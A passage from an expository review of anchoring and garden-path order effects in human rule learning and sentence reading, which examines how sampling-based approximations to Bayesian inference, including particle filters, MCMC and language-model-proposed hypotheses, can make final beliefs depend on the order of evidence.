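# Anchoring and garden-path effects in human learning, and whether approximately Bayesian models reproduce them

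## What are anchoring and garden-path effects, and why do they trouble Bayesian accounts of learning?

Anchoring and garden-path effects occur when early evidence continues to shape what a person believes after all the evidence is in. Suppose a café customer is trying to work out which orders come with a free biscuit. The customer sees two small coffees served with biscuits and decides that coffee gets a biscuit. Four large teas then arrive with biscuits, and the customer concludes that coffee gets a biscuit and that the café must also have an offer on tea this week. Another customer sees the same six orders with the teas first, decides that large drinks get a biscuit, and assumes that a careless waiter gave biscuits with the small coffees. Both customers saw the same evidence, but each kept their first guess. A difference in final belief that comes only from the order of the evidence is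 called an order effect.

Inductive learning is working out a general rule from particular cases. The café customer does this by watching. A learner who orders a small tea to see whether a biscuit comes with it is also engaged in active inquiry, in which the learner chooses the tests. Fränken, Theodoropoulos and Bramley (2022) studied both together in *Algorithms of Adaptation in Inductive Inference*. Their participants ran small experiments in a simulated environment that obeyed a hidden rule, made predictions about new cases and wrote down a guess at the rule. After more evidence, they revised their predictions and guesses. Researchers can therefore look for traces of a person's early guess in their later one.

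### Rules built from parts

The customer could consider many more candidate rules, or hypotheses, than "coffee" and "large". "Coffee or anything large" would explain all six orders without assuming offers or careless waiters, and so would "any drink before noon", if it is morning. Such hypotheses are rich in the sense that a learner builds them from a small stock of parts, with no limit on how many parts go into one.

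Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, describe a learning problem simple enough that the possible rules of each length can be counted. A "magic egg" with some stripes and spots touches a stick made of segments, and the stick changes length. The learner has to find the rule that gives the new length. Rules can combine the numbers of stripes, spots and segments with the whole numbers from 0 to 3, using addition, subtraction and multiplication. With one operation a learner can write 147 rules, such as "segments plus two" or "stripes times segments". With two operations there are 6,174, and with three, more than 324,000. Many of these are different ways of writing the same function, but rules can be made longer without limit.

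Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, make this a general theory in which concepts combine as words do in a language and also carry degrees of belief. In their running example, a tug-of-war, someone who hears that player A beat player B, and that B then beat three other people, will infer that A is strong, though A has pulled only once. Learning that B wasn't trying against A weakens the inference. The same few concepts (strength, effort and team) apply to teams of any size and to new players. A theory of learning therefore needs a way to distribute credence over an unlimited set of rules and update it as evidence arrives.

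### Why the order should not matter

Bayes' rule supplies the way of moving it. Write *h* for a hypothesis and *e*₁, *e*₂, … *e*ₜ for the examples. The prior, p(*h*), is the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood, p(*e* | *h*), is the probability of an example if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the credence afterwards, and when the examples are independent of one another given the hypothesis, it is proportional to a product:

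p(*h* | *e*₁, … *e*ₜ) ∝ p(*h*) × p(*e*₁ | *h*) × p(*e*₂ | *h*) × … × p(*e*ₜ | *h*)

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of each example, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors, so the posterior is the same for every order of the examples. A learner can therefore update after each example (online inference) or reason once over the whole set (batch inference) and reach the same posterior. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) write the rule both ways in a single line, as the previous posterior times the newest likelihood and as the prior times all the likelihoods.

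For a numerical example, suppose there are only three candidate rules for the café, the longer one starts with slightly less credence, and the staff follow the true rule nine times in ten. An order that should get a biscuit then gets one with probability 0.9, and any other order gets one with probability 0.1.

| Evidence so far | "Coffee" | "Large" | "Coffee or large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% |
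| Two small coffees only | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| Four large teas only | under 0.1% | 67% | 33% |
| All six, in either order | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

Halfway through, the two customers should disagree strongly. After the sixth order they should agree again, both settling on the compound rule, but in fact neither of them reached it.

Giving people a different prior, the usual way to reconcile a Bayesian account with an awkward finding, does not help here. The prior is one more factor in the product, so any prior, over any set of hypotheses, gives the same posterior in both orders. The result could fail, however, if the independence condition does not hold. If the café might change its policy during the morning, the order of the drinks is itself evidence, and a sensible customer would give the later ones more weight. Experimenters who want to detect a true order effect therefore need a task in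 which the rule stays fixed and the learners know that it does.

In active inquiry, a learner's choice of test depends on earlier results but on nothing else that bears on the truth of the rule. The choice therefore drops out of the calculation, and the posterior depends only on the tests and their outcomes. But two learners with different early guesses will tend to run different tests and so collect different evidence. Their final beliefs may then differ without any order effect.

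Some departures from Bayes' rule also leave the order of examples irrelevant. People often move their beliefs less than the evidence warrants, which psychologists call conservatism. If a learner discounts every example to the same degree, each likelihood moves toward one in the same way, and their product is still the same in any order. An order effect requires a learner who treats an example differently depending on when it comes.

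Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe decades of research suggesting that human induction approximates Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule implies that the order of the evidence should not affect a learner's final beliefs, but in laboratory experiments it does. Most models that try to account for both findings keep the Bayesian posterior as the target and suppose that people approximate it by considering a handful of hypotheses at a time.

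### Anchoring

The word anchoring comes from research on numerical estimates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10 and 45 when it gave 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value and usually adjust it too little.

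Another of their experiments is closer to the learning of rules. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median estimate of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman reasoned that the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the partial result, which was larger for the group that started with 8. The students made the anchor themselves from the first part of the material, even though a product, like a posterior, does not depend on the order in which its terms are combined.

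Anchoring also affects stated probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, by naming a value for each that they thought had 9 to 1 odds of the true figure lying to one side of it. They gave the median values to a second group and asked for the odds. Without bias, the second group would also have answered 9 to 1. Their median answer was 3 to 1, closer to even odds, which Tversky and Kahneman took to be the starting point for some of the group.

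In concept learning, the anchor is an early hypothesis. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has on estimates is an error. But an early hypothesis usually rests on real examples, and a good Bayesian learner would not drop it at the first surprise. Anchoring is therefore the tendency of a revised guess to keep features of an earlier one *beyond what the evidence supports*. To show it, an experimenter has to establish how much the evidence supports, because a second guess can resemble the first for good reason. This can be done by calculating a posterior or by comparing learners who saw the same examples in a different order.

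### The garden path

The term "garden path" comes from the study of reading, and from the idiom for misleading someone. *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) uses the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader tends to take the deer as the thing that the man hunted. But "ran" needs a subject, and only the deer can be that subject, so the reader has to go back and reinterpret the sentence. Researchers had generally assumed that a reader either repairs the misreading completely or fails to understand the sentence. *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013) reports later work suggesting that the misreading sometimes survives the repair. A reader may finish the sentence knowing that the deer ran into the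 woods but still believing that the man was hunting it, much as the café customer accepts the biscuits with the teas but keeps the rule about coffee.

Garden paths in sentences are only partly like those in concept learning. Surprisal theory measures a word's difficulty by how improbable the word is in its context, so an exact Bayesian reader would also stumble at "ran". In *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) use an invented word that has probability 0.5 under one analysis of a sentence and 0.004 under the other. The word's surprisal is about 1.3 bits if the context makes the first analysis 80 per cent likely, and about 3.3 bits if it makes it 20 per cent likely. An exact Bayesian reader therefore has more difficulty on the garden path, but then recovers fully. Word order is also part of a sentence's meaning, whereas the examples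 of a rule can be shuffled without changing what a learner should believe. Researchers measure difficulty at one word when they study sentences, but a lasting difference in belief when they study concepts.

Researchers who study concept learning do not use the two names consistently. Zhao and colleagues use "garden-pathing" for cases where complicated early examples lead people into elaborate guesses that keep them from finding a simpler rule that the full evidence supports. Piriyakulkij and colleagues write "*anchoring* or *garden-pathing*", as if the words were synonyms, for any case where a category that looked likely early on dominates later inferences, even when later data are evidence against it.

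Anchoring occurs when a revised guess keeps features of an earlier one. A garden-path effect is an order effect in which early evidence leads to a hypothesis that keeps the learner from finding a better one, so demonstrating it requires at least two orders of evidence and some standard of "better". The customer who believes in coffee plus an offer on tea is anchored. If that customer would have found "coffee or large" had the drinks come in a mixed order, there is also a garden-path effect. A customer who ends with "coffee, and also anything large" has the right rule, and is anchored only in how it is expressed.

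### Three ways to reproduce an effect

Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that their model reproduces "quantitative signatures" of human learning, including anchoring and garden-pathing. A claim to reproduce an effect can mean three things, and each requires different evidence.

The weakest test is whether the model gets the **direction** of the effect right, leaning toward the early examples when people do. Exact Bayesian updating fails even this test because it predicts no difference between orders. But any mechanism that gives extra weight to early evidence will pass, whether or not it resembles how people learn.

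Models have more trouble matching the size of these effects than their direction. According to Maina-Kilaas and Levy, the surprisal that large language models assign to words predicts reading times across many languages, but it consistently underpredicts the difficulty when a sentence breaks the structure the reader expected. They prove that a reader who holds only a few analyses at once would show larger garden-path effects than one who holds them all. This changes the prediction in the right direction, but their simulations use chosen probabilities in a hypothetical experiment, so their results do not show whether the enlarged effect is as large as the human one. Even a match in size would be partly the modeller's doing if the modeller picked the number of hypotheses to produce it. A better test is to fix that number on some data and predict other data.

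The remaining sense is **relative fit**, meaning that the model accounts for people's responses better than its rivals do. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 570 participants, who each made 16 predictions of a stick's length, with 17 possible answers every time. They scored each model on the probability it gave to the answers people chose, and judged it by how much it improved on pure guessing, which scores about −25,839 on the logarithmic scale. To keep models from gaining an advantage just by having adjustable settings, they tuned them on three of the four sequences of lessons and scored them on the fourth.

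A model can score well on this measure without reproducing the effect itself. One of the rivals was a Bayesian rule learner that had the same parts to build with but could not store and reuse what it had built earlier. It easily outperformed the regression and similarity models but failed to reproduce the difference between two orders of the same lessons. A model can also fit better than its rivals without matching people exactly. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared learning curves for 100 procedures in a task where people infer a procedure for transforming lists of numbers. Their model came closest to the human curve for 70 of them, and they acknowledge that it does not capture every detail of those curves.

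## How can a learner that approximates Bayes' rule come to depend on order?

The café customers had three rules to weigh. Most learners face far more hypotheses, because the number of possible hypotheses grows much faster than the number of things they describe. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, count the ways of sorting objects into groups, each of which is a simple hypothesis. Three objects allow 5 groupings and ten objects allow 115,975. Nobody could keep a separate credence for each grouping and update them all with every new example.

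Statisticians have the same difficulty and often handle it with Monte Carlo methods, which replace a probability distribution with a sample from it. If 70 out of 100 sampled hypotheses are "coffee or large", the learner gives that rule a credence of about 70 per cent. With enough samples, the estimate can get arbitrarily close to the exact posterior. Sanborn and colleagues proposed that people also reason with samples, but small ones. A small sample leaves out most hypotheses, and what the learner saw first can determine which ones.

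### Losing a hypothesis

Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, keeps a fixed number of hypotheses called particles, each with a weight. When a new example arrives, the learner

1. multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of the example under that particle's hypothesis;
2. draws a new set of particles from the old set in proportion to the weights, so that likely hypotheses gain copies and unlikely ones often disappear, and then makes the weights equal again;
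3. in some versions, tries out changes to the particles and keeps those that fit the evidence.

The drawing in step 2 is called resampling. Without it, one or two particles soon have nearly all the weight, and the rest take up memory with very improbable hypotheses.

Bag A holds four red marbles for every blue one, and bag B holds four blue for every red. Someone tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws six marbles from it, putting each one back. The draws are red, red, blue, blue, blue, blue. Each red marble favours A by 4 to 1, and each blue marble favours B by 4 to 1. After two reds the odds are 16 to 1 for A. The next two blues cancel the reds, and the last two bring the odds to 16 to 1 for B, which is a probability of about 94 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, the same marbles in any other order give the same final odds.

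A learner might draw ten particles from the exact posterior after the second marble and only reweight them from then on. Each particle has a 16/17 chance of being A, so all ten are A with probability (16/17)¹⁰, or about 0.55. If they are all A, each blue marble multiplies all ten weights by the same amount, so the learner's credence in A stays at 100 per cent however many blue marbles follow. With a hundred particles, the probability that none is B is only (16/17)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.002.

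If the four blue marbles come first, the ten-particle learner is just as likely to lose a hypothesis after the second marble, but it loses A instead of B. This does little harm because the full evidence favours B. A learner that has lost A ends up certain of B when it should be 94 per cent confident.

| Average credence in B after six marbles | Reds first | Blues first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact updating | 94% | 94% |
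| One hundred particles | 93% | 94% |
| Ten particles | 44% | 94% |

Slightly more than half of the ten-particle learners are certain of A, and the others are at least 96 per cent sure of B. Their average credence in B is 44 per cent, so an experimenter who reported only that average would wrongly suggest that individual learners were undecided between the two.

A learner that resamples more often loses hypotheses faster. If it draws ten new particles from the first ten without seeing another marble, the chance that it has lost B rises from 0.55 to about 0.67.

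In a more realistic problem, early commitment can help as well as harm. Kleinschmidt (2018), in *Learning distributions as they come*, simulated learners discovering from sound alone that English distinguishes /b/ from /p/. The main cue is how soon the vocal cords start to vibrate after the lips open. Kleinschmidt ran particle filters with 10, 100 or 1,000 particles on 200 random sets of sounds, and compared them with a batch method that could revisit all the sounds it had received. When the prior strongly favoured few categories, the larger filters put nearly all their probability on the correct number, two. The batch method put 15 to 20 per cent on other numbers even at its best setting. When the prior favoured few categories less strongly, the filters kept adding categories beyond two because they could not return to a simpler answer they had dropped. Filters with more particles generally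 came closer to the batch method.

### Readers who lose the right analysis

Garden-path sentences were an early test of particle filters against human behavior. In *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing*, Levy, Reali and Griffiths built a filter in which each particle is a partial grammatical analysis of the words so far. One of their examples is "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped", which is grammatical if someone brought the woman the sandwich and she then tripped. Most readers first assume that she did the bringing, and many never find the correct reading.

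With 1,000 particles, the filter strongly favoured the wrong reading until the last word, then moved 63 per cent of its credence to the right one. With 20 particles, 83 per cent of runs had a workable analysis as far as "kitchen", but only 17 per cent still had one after "tripped". In the failed runs, no surviving particle fit the last word. A parser that keeps every analysis recovers in a single pass, so it cannot explain why some readers give up.

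Readers also find it harder to recover from some garden paths the longer they have held the wrong reading, which psycholinguists call digging-in. For example, "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" becomes harder if "that was brown and graceful" follows "the deer". The description is almost no evidence about whether the man was hunting the deer, so exact updating gives little reason for the extra difficulty. A particle filter resamples at every word, so a longer phrase gives it more chances to lose the correct analysis. Levy and colleagues concede that exact inference might explain part of the effect, because objects in English tend to be longer than subjects, which makes a long phrase weak evidence that "the deer" is an object.

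Thirty-two English speakers rated the difficulty of 40 sentences on a scale from 0 to 10. As the model predicted, they rated the long ambiguous sentences hardest and the short unambiguous ones easiest. Digging-in also requires that length add more difficulty to ambiguous sentences than to unambiguous ones. Length did so reliably in sentences like "Tom heard the gossip about the neighbors wasn't true". In sentences like the one about the deer, the effect was reliable across participants but not across sentences, so a few of the items may have produced it. The ratings support the direction of the effect, but people rated whole sentences, whereas the model gives the chance of failing at a particular word.

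Maina-Kilaas and Levy extend the account to readers who do recover. They prove that resampling raises a word's average surprisal, the measure of its difficulty, even when the extra words carry no information. On average, resampling doesn't change the probability that readers give to the word. But surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the large increase for a reader who has lost the right analysis outweighs the small decrease for a reader who has lost the wrong one. In the misleading context, their invented word has a surprisal of about 3.3 bits for a reader who holds both analyses. Their formula for endless resampling gives 6.6 bits, because each reader ends up with one analysis, and for four readers in five it is the wrong one.

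The increase at each round is roughly inversely proportional to the number of particles, so the size of digging-in effects could help researchers estimate how many analyses readers hold. Maina-Kilaas and Levy also note that the account would be weakened if experiments failed to find robust digging-in during reading. In that case, people probably don't resample regularly and must keep improbable analyses for longer than seems rational.

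### Getting it back

Levy and colleagues point out that the variety of hypotheses in a basic particle filter can only shrink, so the filter never recovers an analysis it missed early. Statisticians therefore often add a revision step (step 3 in the list above), usually Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

A learner using MCMC starts from one hypothesis and repeatedly considers a small change to it. If the changed hypothesis has a higher posterior probability, the learner adopts it. Otherwise, the learner adopts it with a probability equal to its posterior probability divided by that of the current hypothesis. This ratio depends only on the priors and likelihoods of the two hypotheses, so the learner never has to sum over all possible hypotheses. This simple version of MCMC assumes that each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse.

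After all six marbles, a learner who holds A and tries B always switches, because B is 16 times as probable. A learner who holds B and tries A switches one time in 16. These switches balance when 16 learners hold B for every one who holds A, which is the ratio of the posterior probabilities.

Suppose the ten-particle learner who has lost B now takes one such step with each particle, proposing the other bag every time. All ten particles move to B. After a second step, about one in 16 has gone back to A, and with further steps the average credence in B settles at 94 per cent, which removes the order effect.

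It can do this only if the learner remembers the marbles as well as the particles, because the step compares how well A and B explain all six marbles. The learner also has to think of B. This is easy with two bags, but in a rich set of hypotheses a small change usually leads to a close neighbour of the current rule. If the only route from A to B goes through a third hypothesis 64 times less probable than A, a learner who proposes that hypothesis ten times still has an 85 per cent chance of never leaving A. A learner may therefore fail to reach a better hypothesis even when it fits everything the learner remembers. A later section examines the evidence on how far people make such local edits to rules and causal diagrams, and the use of a language model to propose bolder changes.

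MCMC can also work without a particle filter, as a batch method. Sanborn and colleagues describe one form, Gibbs sampling, in which the learner has all the objects in view and repeatedly reconsiders the group of one object while leaving the others in place. After a long enough run, the result no longer depends on the starting point, so the order in which the objects arrived has no effect. The early part of the run, when the starting point still matters, is called the burn-in, and statisticians discard it.

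### Holding only one hypothesis

Keeping one hypothesis at a time does not by itself create an order effect. Under the win-stay, lose-sample method, a learner who sees a new example keeps the current hypothesis with a probability equal to the example's likelihood under that hypothesis. Otherwise, the learner draws a new hypothesis from the posterior given all the examples so far. For example, if 80 per cent of the marbles are red and the rest are blue under hypothesis A, a learner who holds A keeps it 80 per cent of the time after a red marble and 20 per cent of the time after a blue one.

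Across many such learners, the share who hold each hypothesis matches the exact posterior after every marble. If a group's shares match the old posterior, the fraction of the group who stay with a hypothesis equals its old share times the likelihood of the marble, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to its new posterior. The rest draw directly from the new posterior, so the whole group's shares match it too. After all six marbles, 94 per cent of the group holds B, whichever order they came in.

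Individual learners still tend to keep their current guesses. Among learners who have seen two reds and then a blue, those who held A before the blue have a 16 per cent chance of holding B after it, and those who already held B have an 84 per cent chance. After all six marbles, these chances are 94.0 and 96.5 per cent, so the early guess has almost no effect by then. A learner's successive guesses can therefore resemble each other more than the evidence warrants while the group shows no order effect.

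Win-stay, lose-sample avoids order effects by assuming that the learner can draw a fresh hypothesis from the full posterior, but it doesn't explain how. A learner with limited memory and time would struggle to do this. If the learner instead looks for a replacement near the old hypothesis, as in a short run of MCMC, the order of the evidence matters again.

### Learning categories one object at a time

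Sanborn and colleagues tested small samples on category learning, starting from a model by the psychologist John Anderson. In Anderson's model, a learner sorts objects into clusters and uses the clusters to predict the label or features of a new object. Under the prior, the chance that a new object joins a cluster is proportional to the number of objects already in it, and there is always some chance that it starts a new cluster. The exact posterior over all possible clusterings does not depend on the order of the objects.

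But Anderson needed a practical procedure, and chose one that puts each object into the most probable cluster at the time and never moves it. This procedure can depend on order with as few as three objects. Suppose that a learner knows nothing in advance about how common each feature is, and that a second object is equally likely to join the first or to start a new cluster. The learner first sees a large black circle. If a large black square comes next, it shares two of the circle's three features. The probability of the square's features is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, about 0.15, in the circle's cluster and 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, about 0.13, in a new one, so the square joins the circle. A large white square then joins them too, because a cluster that already has two members is more likely to gain the next object.

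If the white square comes second, it shares only its size with the circle. Its probability in the circle's cluster is now about 0.07, so it starts its own cluster. The black square later joins one of the two clusters, but the procedure cannot merge them.

Sanborn and colleagues replaced the fixed choice with a particle filter. With one particle, the learner still puts each object into a cluster for good, but chooses the cluster at random in proportion to its probability. The three shapes give these chances of ending with a single cluster:

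| Learner | Black square second | White square second |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 31% | 31% |
| Anderson's procedure | 100% | 0% |
| One particle | 33% | 28% |

The one-particle learner depends on order much less than Anderson's does, and on average it is close to the exact posterior, though each individual learner commits to one clustering.

Sanborn and colleagues compared these algorithms with the full posterior and with several existing sets of human data. Their particle filter and Gibbs sampler came closer to the posterior than Anderson's procedure and fitted people's responses at least as well. They concluded that a filter with a single particle describes human inferences well. But group averages are poor evidence of how many hypotheses each person holds because, as the table suggests, the average of many one-particle learners can look much like the answer of a learner who keeps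 the whole posterior. The single-particle model is more useful for explaining why individuals differ and why a person might stick with an early arrangement of the objects.

Later researchers have often assumed a single particle. Teng, Wenliang and Zhang, in *Bounded rationality in structured density estimation*, showed 21 people a sequence of dots on a line and asked them to describe the clusters that had produced it. People's descriptions were closer to the true distribution after 70 dots than after 10, but the participants typically reported two or three clusters whether there was one or four. When there was only one cluster, seeing more dots led them to report more clusters.

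Teng and colleagues modelled each participant with one particle and fitted the prior. The best-fitting prior made learners more reluctant to add a cluster the more they already had, and this prior itself gives different answers for different orders. They defend this prior by arguing that a learner who updates after each dot can avoid order effects only by remembering every earlier dot and being ready to reassign it. Their model therefore depends on order through both the prior and the single particle, and we can't tell from a good fit how much each contributes.

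### Stopping early

Numerical anchoring, such as the effect of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, has a related explanation based on time instead of memory. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, proposed that people estimate a number by running MCMC from an initial value. They repeatedly consider a small adjustment and accept or reject it according to how plausible the result is. A person who stops early, during the burn-in, gives an estimate still biased toward the starting value, and Lieder and colleagues argue that stopping then can be the best thing to do.

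The argument depends on diminishing returns. Write *t* for the number of adjustments and γ for the cost of the time that each one takes. The best number of adjustments is the one that minimises

(expected cost of the error after *t* adjustments) + γ × *t*

The first term shrinks by a roughly constant proportion with each adjustment, while the second grows by a constant amount. Suppose the anchor is 10 units from the right answer, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining distance on average, and the penalty for error is one point per unit. The first adjustment reduces that penalty by 2 points and the seventh by about 0.5. If each adjustment carries a penalty of half a point, it is best to stop after seven, with 2.1 units of bias left. If the penalty is a full point, it is best to stop after four, with 4.1 units left. For a given number of adjustments, the bias is also proportional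 to the anchor's distance from the right answer, because each adjustment removes a fixed share of the remaining distance.

The theory therefore predicts that people will adjust more when errors are costly and less when time is costly. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. Participants saw ten past departure times for a bus, then predicted when a passenger who had reached the stop at a given time would leave. In some blocks they lost 30 points for each second they took, in some they lost 10 points for each unit of error, and in others both penalties or neither applied. The first experiment gave no anchor, so the researchers inferred one from the pattern of errors. In the second, the anchor was a time shortly after the first or the second scheduled bus, and participants first said whether the passenger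 would leave before or after it.

| Share of the distance from anchor to actual time that people covered | No anchor given | Anchor given |
|---|---|---|
| Free time, free errors | 44% | 30% |
| Free time, costly errors | 58% | 44% |
| Costly time, free errors | 20% | 25% |
| Costly time, costly errors | 43% | 32% |

In both experiments, people adjusted further from the anchor when errors were costly and less when time was costly. The anchors also affected their predictions, which averaged a delay of 12.1 minutes after the late anchor and 10.0 minutes after the early one.

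The percentages are harder to interpret. Actual departure times were random, so even someone who knew the distribution of delays would overestimate short delays and underestimate long ones. Some of the shortfall in people's adjustments would therefore occur without anchoring. The differences between conditions are stronger evidence, because the costs varied while the average delay stayed the same.

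One objection is that a theorist can choose a cost γ that makes any observed bias optimal. In the example with a starting distance of 10 units, seven adjustments are best if each costs between 0.42 and 0.52 points. Eight are best if each costs a little less, and none are worth making if each costs more than 2 points. Saying that people stopped adjusting because thinking was costly therefore explains nothing unless there is other evidence of the cost.

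Researchers can answer this objection by setting the costs in advance and predicting what will change. Lieder and colleagues did this, and their predictions could have failed. Earlier studies had suggested that paying people for accuracy reduces the bias from an anchor they generate themselves but not from one they are given. In these experiments, incentives reduced the bias from both. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) makes this approach a general programme that treats human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources.

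This answers the objection only in part. The experiments tested the direction of each change, and almost any theory in which careful thought takes time would predict the same directions. The penalties for time and error each had only two levels, and Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that people might simply switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating instead of gradually changing the number of adjustments. The experimenters also controlled only the penalty for time, not the burden of mental effort. When only errors were penalized, participants had good reason to keep adjusting. If anchoring remained in that condition, the theorist has to attribute it to mental effort and is again free to choose how much weight effort gets. A stricter test would estimate that weight in one task and use it to predict the bias in another.

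The same mechanism can produce order effects in rule learning if the search starts from the learner's early hypothesis. Suppose someone holds A after two red marbles, sees the four blue ones, and remembers all six, but each proposal has only a one-in-twenty chance of being B. The chance that B has not yet come up is 60 per cent after ten proposals and 8 per cent after fifty. More time to think would therefore shrink this order effect, but it would not help a learner who has lost B from a small set of particles and no longer remembers the marbles.

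## Can a language model supply the hypotheses that people would consider?

A learner whose current hypothesis is bag A can switch to bag B only after thinking of it. This is easy with two bags, but a learner of rules has to construct each candidate, and sampling gives no credence to a rule that the learner never constructs. If a rule is a program with ten parts, each of which could be any of 20 symbols, there are about ten trillion possible programs. A computer that checked a million per second would need about four months to check them all.

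People can learn some rules from only a few examples. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) tested people on 250 "list functions", which are procedures that turn one list of numbers into another. In each of 11 examples per function, participants saw an input list, typed the output they expected and then saw the correct one. Earlier examples stayed on the screen. One function repeats every number, so 1, 3, 9, 7 becomes 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7. Nearly all participants found it within three examples. Another returns the third, second and first numbers of the list, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers of the list. About half of the participants never found it.

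The researchers analysed the answers of 392 people after excluding 106 others who seemed not to be trying. A replication that excluded only one person gave similar results. Most of those who described their programming experience had none, and they did almost as well as the experienced programmers. The median answer took 14.7 seconds, and three quarters took less than 29.5. If people take between half a second and a second to consider a rule, most consider no more than 30 to 60 rules before answering.

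### Searching through programs

Rule and colleagues gave 100 of the functions to several computer models. Enumerate tries programs roughly from shortest to longest. Metagol builds a program as a logical proof of the examples. Fleet uses MCMC, changing parts of a program at random. The researchers' own model, MPL, also uses MCMC, but it searches over operations that revise programs as well as over programs.

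| Model | Search steps per example | Result on the 100 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerate | over 1 million | no better than people at the 25th percentile |
| Metagol | over 1 billion | no better than people at the 25th percentile |
| Fleet | 500,000 | close to people |
| Fleet | 5,000 | far fewer functions learned |
| MPL | 500,000 | close to people |
| MPL | 5,000 | at least 84% of its learning rate with 500,000 |
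| MPL | 20 | still within the range of human performance |

MPL needs less search because its operations start from the examples. One operation writes a program that lists all the examples. Another compares the examples, keeps what they share and puts a variable wherever they differ. These two steps are enough to find the function that returns the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, and so on, even though the finished program is long.

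The advantage depends on having the right operations. MPL found non-recursive solutions to non-recursive problems in 97 per cent of runs, but recursive solutions to recursive problems in only 34 per cent. (A recursive procedure works through a list by applying itself to what remains.) Even with 500,000 steps, MPL never made a correct prediction for 12 functions, including reversing a list and finding its largest number, which people usually get right. Rule and colleagues expect that people use a much larger set of such operations, but someone would have to write each one into the model. A language model offers a wide range of ideas that nobody has to write in.

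### Propose first, then weigh

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, used a language model to suggest rules and Bayes' rule to judge them. The method has four steps:

1. Show the examples to a language model and ask for candidate rules in English.
2. Remove duplicates.
3. Have a language model translate each rule into Python, a programming language, and run the program to see how well the rule fits the examples.
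4. Give each rule a weight equal to its prior times its likelihood, divided by the total for all the candidates.

The learner's credence that a new item belongs to the concept is the total weight of the rules that include it.

Ellis first applied the method to the "number game", in which people see a few numbers from a hidden set and rate how likely other numbers are to belong to it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are almost certain that the set is the powers of two. The numbers from 1 to 100 include 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers. If the examples are random draws from the set, each is about 7 times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers", and the four together are about 2,600 times as likely.

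With 50 to 100 proposals, the method closely matched the average ratings of eight people. An earlier Bayesian model of the same task considered more than 5,000 hypotheses. The fit was poor when Ellis drew candidates from the prior without showing the language model the examples. It was also worse when the candidates were in Python instead of English.

Ellis then tested the method on a harder task, using existing data from 1,596 participants. People saw groups of coloured shapes and worked out what the invented word "wudsy" meant, for example "the largest blue one". With 100 proposals for each group of shapes, the method explained 81 per cent of the variance in people's answers. A random search through logical formulas fitted somewhat less well after about a billion proposals. That search also used examples that the participants had not yet seen, so it does not model how a person searches.

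Part of the close fit came from the prior. Ellis fitted almost 400 parameters, nearly all of them in the prior, to people's judgments and then tested the model on judgments not used in the fitting. This tuning was critical for the shapes.

Ellis concedes that the model does not account well for garden-pathing and anchoring. It keeps every rule proposed so far and scores each one again on all the examples. The only explicit effect of order is a form of forgetting, which multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood of example *k* out of *K* by

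(1 + *K* − *k*)^−β

If β is one half, the first of nine examples counts a third as much as the ninth. This kind of forgetting gives more weight to recent evidence, whereas anchoring favours early evidence.

### Carrying a few rules forward

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), by Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld, Le and Ellis, introduced LLM-SMC-S, an online form of sequential Monte Carlo in which a language model supplies the proposals. Each particle is a rule written both in English, which determines the prior, and as a Python program, which determines the likelihood. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use a later version of the method in their 2026 work.

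The prior favours short descriptions. For list functions it is p(*h*) ∝ 1/|*h*|, where |*h*| is the length of the rule. For number rules it is p(*h*) ∝ e^−(number of words), which penalises length much more heavily. The likelihood allows for a small chance θ that an example carries the wrong label. For an example with input *x* and output *y*,

p(*e* | *h*) ∝ 1 − θ if the program returns *y*, and θ if it returns anything else.

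The researchers set θ to 0.01 while generating rules, then fitted it to the human data and tested it on data left out of the fitting.

At θ = 0.01, each example that a rule gets wrong divides its score by 99. For list functions, doubling the length of a rule only halves its score, so a rule that fits every example nearly always scores highest. For number rules, each extra word divides the score by about 2.7, so a short rule with one exception scores higher than a rule that fits every example but is five words longer. A learner with this prior could reasonably dismiss an awkward number as a mistake, whether it came first or last.

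The procedure starts by asking the language model for rules that might explain the first example, and then weighting and resampling them. For each later example, it

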